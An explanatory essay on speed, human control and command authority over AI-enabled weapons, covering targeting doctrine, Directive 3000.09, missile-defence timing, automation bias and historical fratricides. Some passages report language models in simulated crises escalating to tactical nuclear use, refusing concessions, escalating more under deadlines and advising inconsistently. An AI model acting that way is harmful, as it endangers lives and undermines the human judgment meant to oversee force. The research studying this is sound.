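# Speed, Control and Authority over AI-Enabled Attack and Defence Systems

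## What these systems are and how military command is organised

AI-enabled attack and defence systems are weapons, and the software behind weapons, that use artificial intelligence to help find targets, decide how to attack them and carry out the attack. Some are drones or missiles. Others are programs that propose targets to an officer, divide tasks among hundreds of drones, or attack and defend computer networks. Armed forces want them mainly because they work faster than people and can keep operating after an enemy has jammed the radio link to an operator. They are hard to govern for much the same reasons. An army governs the use of force by giving orders to people, who can question an order, refuse it, or stand trial for carrying it out, and it is not obvious where a program fits into that arrangement.

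The United States has published its rules on the subject at some length, and others in the wider debate now use its terms. The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, writes most of these rules. It has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

### One target, from detection to damage report

A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to assessing the result of a strike on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A kill chain might begin when a surveillance drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher along a road behind the front.

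Commanders have already told their staff which targets matter most and where to look, so an analyst watching the video flags the truck (find). Other sensors turn towards it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and the staff estimate how long it will stay exposed (fix). They then keep it in view (track), and if they lose it they may have to start again. The next step, which the Air Force calls "target", can be the longest of the six. The staff choose a weapon and check the truck against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when and within what limits forces may fight. They also estimate the harm to anyone nearby and obtain approval to attack. They then confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it (engage). Afterwards they check whether the truck was destroyed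 and decide whether to recommend a second strike (assess).

The whole sequence may have to finish within minutes, so the Air Force tries to run some steps at the same time. An armed drone that itself spots the truck can find and fix it in almost a single step, and may need little coordination between approval and firing.

AI can do some of this work inside the munition. If a drone loses its radio link, image-recognition software can keep it on course for the truck. Ukraine used such drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. The operators still picked the final targets on their screens, according to the Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

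Headquarters can also use AI in decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action for a human to approve. Such a system would place the launcher near the top of a list and perhaps suggest a weapon. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting.

Orchestration software has a broader role, fusing sensor data and assigning targets and tasks to many weapons at once. It might detect the truck in one drone's video and send another drone nearby to hit it. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, and later added drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains the appeal of such software by the number of people that drone strikes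 require. A strike by one small piloted drone typically occupies three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike, and Ukraine flies hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

An automated cyber tool would attack the launcher's communications or the network that feeds it data, not the truck. The U.S. Air Force applies the same six steps to attacks without explosives, and lists cyber operations among the packages planners can hold ready for targets that appear suddenly.

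*Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, mentions the use of the large AI models behind chatbots for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon ran one inside an autonomous weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role in these systems by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person initiates or approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

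These phrases come from the debate, not the rules. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Before its latest revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and the revision did not add it. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack.

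A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. Because autonomy is defined by what a weapon can do and semi-autonomy by what people intend it to do, one drone can fit both definitions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to weapons that an operator supervises, and "out of the loop" to autonomous weapons. This scheme is useful but slightly inaccurate, because the Department of Defense also counts supervised weapons as autonomous. A supervised weapon can select and attack a target without further input, even though an operator can override it.

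The department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service interprets this to mean that a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon has exercised that judgment, even if the weapon then operates on its own.

The directive's wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the President gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The 2023 text is still the public version.

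### A ship's gun, a loitering munition and a list of targets

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that can fire 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles that have got past a warship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a threat by itself, then assess whether the threat has been destroyed. These steps are almost the whole kill chain. In automatic mode, nobody approves the attack on a particular missile, because the crew accepted attacks on anything that fits the gun's criteria when they switched the mode on. Phalanx in this mode is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition, with a human on the loop as long as a sailor is watching and can stop it. A later version has control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before the gun engages, according to *Last line of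 defense*, by the manufacturer, RTX. If the crew holds fire until an operator has done this, a human is back in the loop.

Phalanx first went to sea in 1980, long before modern machine learning. It still meets the definition because the Pentagon's categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. Autonomy and AI are separate, although AI greatly widens the range of targets a machine can recognise. The Pentagon exempts supervised defence of crewed ships with guns like this one from the senior-level approval it requires for most other autonomous weapons.

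Loitering munitions are harder to classify. These are armed drones that can circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys radar transmitters, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous. That seems right, because a class of radar is not a specific target group. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 do not count as autonomous, because an operator flew the munition and selected the target, and the software took over only for the final dive or if the link failed.

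Whether a drone counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how its users choose to operate it. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a full mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in practice. Outsiders may be unable to tell which way a drone was used. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Inspecting the hardware would not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how the users set up the drones for those attacks.

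Experts use "autonomous" to describe different levels of capability. Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in Ukraine in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but also holds that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", which would require a drone to take a goal and work out its own route, navigation, target and method of attack. The Pentagon's definition is much less demanding, and the V2U already meets it if the reports are accurate.

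Just Security describes a case that the directive leaves open. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones search for them one at a time. An operator selected the formation, but it is much less clear whether the operator selected a lone tank in a wood, which may not have belonged to the formation.

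Semi-autonomous weapons may cue possible targets to an operator and prioritise selected ones, provided that the operator keeps control of the selection. Software that ranks targets for an officer also has a human in the loop if the officer approves each name on the list, but it may not be a weapon system, in which case the directive does not cover it. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities either, whether or not a person approves each action.

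CSIS wants to close part of this gap by extending the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. This is reasonable, because the Pentagon's test concerns what a system does, so where the code runs should not matter. But the extended definition would cover the ranking program only if someone removed the officer or the officer's approval became a formality.

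### Services, combatant commands and the line between them

A chain of command is the line along which orders pass down and responsibility passes back up. In outline, it runs from a political leader to a defence minister, then to an operational commander, and then to the unit that acts. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *§ 162. Combatant commands* sets the top of the chain, which runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. That commander arranges the chain below. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, can pass on orders but does not command any forces.

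A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a function, such as cyber operations. The United States had 11 of them when the Pentagon announced another for autonomous warfare, AutoWarCom, on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The services, such as the Army, Navy and Air Force, generally recruit, train and equip forces rather than the combatant commands doing so, and then assign them to the commands, which use them. Forces not assigned to a combatant command stay under their service, in a separate line of authority that runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the civilian head of their military department.

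The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command and control traces this arrangement to the early 1980s, when a hostage rescue in Iran and a Marine deployment to Beirut went badly. Some observers blamed confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. Congress responded by establishing the current arrangement in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986.

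The split also divides responsibility for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense makes the military departments responsible for designing and testing the systems and for training their operators, and makes combatant commanders responsible for using them in keeping with that design, testing and training. If a drone mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher, the Air Force may have tested its software too little, or a regional commander may have sent it over terrain for which nobody had tested it. The two lines of authority meet only at the Secretary of Defense.

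### Command and control

Command and control are different things, though soldiers often use the words together. In the joint American definition that the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* reproduces, command is a commander's lawful authority over subordinates, along with responsibility for the mission, the resources and the welfare of the troops. Control is the means of directing and correcting what a force does. *MCDP 6* also gives an older definition of control as pressure that makes a group respond as directed, while the Marine Corps' *Tactics* treats control in a decentralised force as feedback on what an action has done, which lets the commander adjust the next one.

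The columnist Joey Gagnard argues in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that autonomy lets a commander delegate control to a machine while keeping command. The commander might tell a system to watch an area, or to find and destroy targets in an area with no civilians, but remains responsible for the results.

This is hard to fault as a statement of where responsibility should lie, but less convincing as a description of what happens. If control includes feedback, a commander who launches a drone that cannot report back is still responsible for it but no longer has the means to meet that responsibility. How much that matters depends on the weapon. A sailor beside a Phalanx loses little, because the gun defends one ship and the off switch is within reach. An officer whose drones are hunting scattered tanks beyond radio range may learn of a mistake only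 from the wreckage.

Any state that fields such systems must settle five questions. Who approves a weapon or program before a unit receives it? Who orders an attack, and can that person delegate the power to a subordinate or set conditions in advance for a machine to apply? Who owns the weapons, software and AI models, some of which may belong to private companies? Will a military service, an existing combatant command or a new organisation operate them? Who is accountable if a system attacks the wrong target, such as a truck wrongly identified as carrying a launcher?

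## Speed: when there is no time for a human decision

The usual argument for letting a machine approve its own attacks is that events move too fast for a person to decide. This can mean that engagement time is too short or that throughput is too low. Engagement time is the time between when a defender can first detect a threat and when it is too late to stop it. Throughput is the number of decisions a headquarters can make in a day. Extra staff can raise throughput but cannot lengthen engagement time, though people often treat the two shortages as the same problem.

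### A missile over the horizon

The curve of the Earth hides a missile skimming the waves from a warship's radar until the missile crosses the radar horizon. The distance to that horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ is the radar's height above the sea and h₂ is the missile's, both in metres. The constant 4.12 accounts for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards so they reach a little past the visible horizon.

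For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second covers it in about 31 seconds.

The crew has less time than this, because the ship has to destroy the missile at a safe distance and its interceptor takes time to get there. Suppose the interceptor averages 900 metres a second and must hit the missile 5 km out. That leaves about 70 seconds against the slower missile and 20 against the faster one for the radar to pick up and track the object and for the crew to judge whether it is hostile and fire.

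A second officer would not help, and might slow the decision if the two had to agree. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres would add about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 8 against the faster. A radar on an aircraft at 8,000 metres would have a horizon of about 378 km, giving 21 minutes' warning of the slower missile and seven of the faster, provided that the aircraft is in position and its radar can detect something so small at that range.

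If the crew doesn't have enough time to decide about a particular missile, it can still make a decision earlier, as when it switches a Phalanx gun to automatic.

### A thousand targets in a day

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, made throughput a public issue. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Lopez, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of Central Command, called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which sounds far too fast for anyone to review them properly.

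But reviewers can work in parallel. If each target takes ten minutes, a thousand targets take about 167 hours, which seven desks staffed round the clock could cover in a day. That would require 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Even at an hour per target, about 42 desks would be enough. The United States had about 50,000 service members in and around the Middle East at the time, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

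This calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because targets do not arrive evenly. In the transcript published by Iran Watch as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine described an opening attack by more than 100 aircraft as a "single, synchronized wave". A Central Command fact sheet, the basis of WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, implies that the second day brought only about a quarter as many targets as the first. Approving 300 targets in a single hour would have required 50 reviewers. Even without such a peak, seven reviewers would have almost no spare capacity, and a backlog from one busy period might last for days. Ten would cope well, because the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than a minute if targets arrive at random at the same average rate.

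Planners can also do much of the reviewing before a war starts. Caine credited the opening strikes to "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, and said hundreds of the targets were preplanned. The figure of 86 seconds therefore measures the pace of the bombing and is weak evidence of how fast anyone made a decision. The later weeks may be a better guide, since more of the targets had presumably been found during the fighting. Cooper gave totals of 5,500 after about ten days and, as Israel National News reported, 10,000 in the fourth week. Between those dates the pace was roughly 300 a day, or one every five minutes.

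The calculation also assumes that several people can approve strikes. If one commander must personally approve every strike, that commander has 86 seconds for each, even working without sleep. Adding reviewers would then improve the files the commander receives but would not give the commander more time to decide.

It also doesn't show whether ten minutes of review would catch a mistake. Seven people who consult the same outdated database will probably all miss the same error. Having enough staff can provide time for review, but it can't make the reviewers independent of the data or of one another. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, thinks old intelligence probably caused the strike on a school in Minab, which human reviewers had checked against satellite imagery. In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026),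 he argues that people remain in the loop, but warns that they may increasingly confirm what the software recommends instead of challenging it.

### Does speed compel autonomy?

Arguments for delegating decisions to machines often use the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, but that the whole loop runs at human speed as long as a person decides. It says an adversary who removes the person will run the loop orders of magnitude faster. The argument usually continues that if the slower side loses, a state that wants to win must hand the decision over too. The Cipher Brief limits its case to certain kinds of decision and starts with cyber operations, where fewer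 lives are directly at stake.

Whether adversaries are faster depends on which activity is measured. The missile in the example leaves the defender 31 seconds whether a program or an admiral launched it, so the defender may need automation even if the attacker has none. Defenders also have little time in cyber operations. The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. There is much less evidence that any rival plans whole campaigns without human approval. The Cipher Brief says only that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling", and a Russian drone that picks its own target is performing a much narrower task than an automated headquarters would.

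Human decision becomes more of a bottleneck as AI speeds up the other steps in an attack. If a strike takes an hour from detection to launch, and five of those minutes go on the decision, removing the decision saves about 8% of the time. If software then cuts the other 55 minutes to one, the same decision takes up five of the remaining six minutes, and removing it would save about 83%.

Cooper said that AI tools in the Iran campaign turned work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", while humans kept the final decision on what to shoot and when. The time savings he described therefore came before that decision. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, the Maven Smart System helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

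Physical delays remain, however. The B-2 bombers that attacked Iran's underground sites flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States. Ten minutes of review is less than 1% of the outward flight, and staff can do it while the bomber is in the air. The same ten minutes would matter much more for an armed drone already circling overhead.

Some of the delay that seems to come from slow human judgment may also come from waiting for somebody senior to become available. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that when political leaders and distant headquarters can watch a battle live, they are tempted to run it in detail. If this wait causes the delay, letting the captain on the spot decide would save the time without any autonomous weapon. Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but want a human to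 keep control of the decision.

The slower side is also much less certain to lose when it is attacking. A ship that fails to stop a missile in 31 seconds gets hit, but an attacker can usually choose when to strike, and a bridge will normally still be there after ten more minutes of checking. The exceptions are targets that move. In the Gulf War of 1991, as Fecteau recalls, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove their launchers away before American aircraft could strike them. A launcher that escapes could hit a city with its next missile, so attackers sometimes face a real deadline.

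Even when there is no time for a human decision, an attacker can often hold fire and try again later, but cannot undo a strike on the wrong truck. Acting quickly also leaves less time to notice that something has gone wrong. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) cites a US Navy test in which a drone was out of human control for only three minutes and capsized a tugboat, forcing the Coast Guard to rescue the captain.

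But if the enemy is faster, the human is the bottleneck and delay is fatal, then a machine must act without waiting for a person, though it need not be free to choose among all possible targets. The ship's crew delegates only the decision to shoot at fast objects heading for the ship, and a navy can narrow that decision further with better sensors or earlier warning. The argument from speed therefore holds for close-in defence against missiles and for some cyber defence, and it has some force for drones that hunt mobile launchers. It is weak for planned strikes, because a few more reviewers would remove most of the time pressure. Jamming is a separate reason to want autonomy, however much time there is.

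### When both sides automate

The main argument against maximum speed is that two automated systems may interact in ways that neither side wanted, even if each does exactly what its owners intended.

The standard analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to a report US regulators published later that year, an investment firm had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling rate to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold many of them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. The slide ended after the exchange's software halted trading in those contracts for five seconds.

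A military version could involve two navies patrolling a strait with uncrewed boats. One navy has programmed its boats to close in on any vessel that jams their signals. The other has programmed its boats to jam anything that comes within five kilometres and to fire on anything that comes within one. The officers who approved these rules would have called both defensive. When two boats meet, the second navy's boat jams the first's, the first's closes in, and the second's opens fire before anyone ashore knows there is a problem. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the common name for the larger fear, a "flash war".

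The analogy fails in several ways. The exchanges had the power to stop all the traders, and they cancelled some of the worst trades afterwards. Two enemies have no such authority over them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a market crash costs money, whereas autonomous weapons could spread violence before people have a chance to intervene. On the other hand, physical combat has limits that electronic trading lacks, because boats have to cross water and eventually run out of ammunition. Cyber weapons have fewer of these limits, and in that respect they resemble the market more closely than drones do.

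Nobody has publicly documented a war that began this way, so the evidence comes from games. RAND, an American research institute, ran one in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. According to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the machines escalated in ways that the human players did not expect and could not manage, and the mood changed once the first people died. One of the researchers, Yuna Wong, had wondered beforehand whether robots might simply destroy each other while nobody cared. The players had also been switching their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, according to RAND's summary of the study. This is worrying because, in the same summary, RAND suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such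 signals, especially those meant to calm things down. One exploratory game can show one way escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

The danger probably varies by country. Horowitz (2026) argues that it depends mainly on how confident a nuclear state is in its second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a nuclear attack and could retaliate. A government that trusts these forces can wait for better information, while one that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike has more reason to connect AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. Horowitz presents this as a preliminary view.

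### Language models in simulated crises

Newer experiments use language models as the players. They test whether the models would recommend escalation, which matters here because a staff with little time will be more inclined to accept the models' advice. They do not test machine speed, because the models answer set questions or play in turns. In an early experiment of this kind, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, all five models escalated. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

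In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action that did not have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

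The most telling result on speed is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne built the time limits into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A fixed last turn is also not the same as having 30 seconds to think. Still, a model that looks cautious in a test with no deadline may behave quite differently when it is about to run out of time.

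The games also included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. The opponent saw only the attack and could not know that part of it was unintended, which is also the problem with the two boats in the strait.

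Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes occurred only when the analysts gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

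League and Dawson suspect that such goals explain the escalation found in other studies more than the character of the models does. They ran each case only a few times and admit that they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference. Even if they are right, their explanation offers limited reassurance, because armed forces give objectives to all the people and systems they send into a conflict.

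In a much larger test, models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose an actual strike less than 2% of the time.

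These results differ from Payne's partly because the two studies measured different things. A single multiple-choice question gives a model no opponent to escalate against, whereas Payne counted whole games, each with many turns in which a nuclear strike could occur. Neither number is a general rate at which AI would start a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and their results apply only to the versions they tested, most of which newer models have since replaced.

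Studies comparing language models with people have had mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of graduate students in four simulations, three of them geopolitical and one about a wildfire. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so this tendency is not unique to models. But the models matched the students' choices less often in the second round, in 16% to 33% of decisions, compared with 25% to 54% in the first. Students are not military commanders, and matching their choices does not make a model's choices good. Still, the drop suggests that a model that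 behaves like its users at the start of a crisis may not continue to do so.

For a headquarters that has to decide quickly, inconsistent advice from a model may be a bigger problem than aggressive advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A headquarters could run the same question many times at once and compare the answers within seconds, but when the answers disagree,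 someone has to work out why, and that takes up time the software was supposed to save.

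## Control: what a supervising human must be able to know and do

A person can be in the loop and still control very little, because the term covers both an officer who approves each strike at a glance and one who spends an hour on each file. Control depends on whether the officer would stop a wrong attack. To do that, the officer needs enough information about the target, enough time to use it, the competence to question the machine's output, and a working way to call the attack off.

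### What supervision requires

Suppose software identifies a truck as a missile launcher and displays a confidence of 0.94. That number means little to an officer who doesn't know whether the software is right 94% of the time about trucks like this one, in this terrain and this weather. The officer also needs evidence from outside the software, because otherwise they are only checking the software against itself. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander in this position who has 90 seconds to decide and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise. The author wants the legal officer to ask first whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI".

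Supervisors can doubt a system competently only if they know how it fails. A crew can know every button on a console without knowing that the radar sometimes shows missiles that are not there. Supervisors also need permission to doubt, because officers will learn to approve if their headquarters treats every refusal as a delay.

Stopping an attack takes time too. When a weapon acts by itself under a monitor's eye, the monitor can intervene only if

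warning time > time to notice + time to judge + time to send the order + time for the weapon to respond.

If a drone alerts its operator 20 seconds before it dives, the operator has 12 seconds to judge, assuming it takes five seconds to notice the alert and three to send and carry out the order. If a second drone sends an alert at the same moment and the operator spends those 12 seconds on the first, no time is left to judge the second.

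If the radio link is lost, a weapon that needs human approval will not attack, which keeps people near the target safe. But a weapon that a human only monitors will carry on unless it is designed to stop. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended must either end the attack or obtain further input from an operator. When an enemy is jamming the link, the weapon cannot receive that input, so it can only end the attack.

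### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery's operators thought it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the 2004 summary of the British military inquiry.

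The inquiry found several weaknesses. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider radar picture. Their training had covered generic threats and taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

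On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending the crew to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, so the crew had given up their means of holding fire without realising it.

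In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong, even though it classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. A crew that knew only the 99.99% figure would have had good reason to trust the software.

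### USS Vincennes, 1988

The board sensibly wanted Patriot's operators to be more involved, but human involvement did not prevent the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked it correctly. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. However, crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them and had identified itself as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

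The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and had less than four minutes between learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's team concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had interpreted the data to fit that expectation. The equipment made this mistake easier because the ship's large screens did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive figures on a small display. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

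This case best supports people who want less human discretion. A machine that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, but one that fired at anything that approached the ship and ignored radio warnings would have shot it down, and someone has to choose the rule beforehand. The case also shows that correct data in a computer are not enough to meet the information condition. The person deciding has to take them in under pressure, perhaps while a colleague is shouting something else.

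### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems that the machine has not flagged (omission errors) and to follow advice that other evidence contradicts (commission errors).

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives wrong advice. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always accurate, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

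Professionals have made the same mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues with 25 airline pilots, every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although other indicators showed no fire. Most of them later remembered additional signs of fire that had never appeared.

A more recent experiment comes closer to targeting. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked more than 500 people to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave random opinions on their answers. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. No lives depended on the answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real headquarters.

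Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more struck a better balance between the two. A short introductory course could therefore do harm if it taught officers only enough to make them rely on AI too much.

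Not every experiment finds that people defer more to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three studies in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including one study of civil servants, and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. People may defer to advice regardless of its source.

The Cove suggests requiring a second authority for some strikes that AI recommends, but this may help less than it seems to. A 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss what the automation missed and to follow it when it was wrong. A second officer would be more useful with a separate source of information, such as a live video feed that the software has not used.

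### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender is an Israeli military program that cross-references intelligence about people in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to his report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, even though the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) treats the case as evidence that flexible standards of human judgment can weaken until oversight is only nominal.

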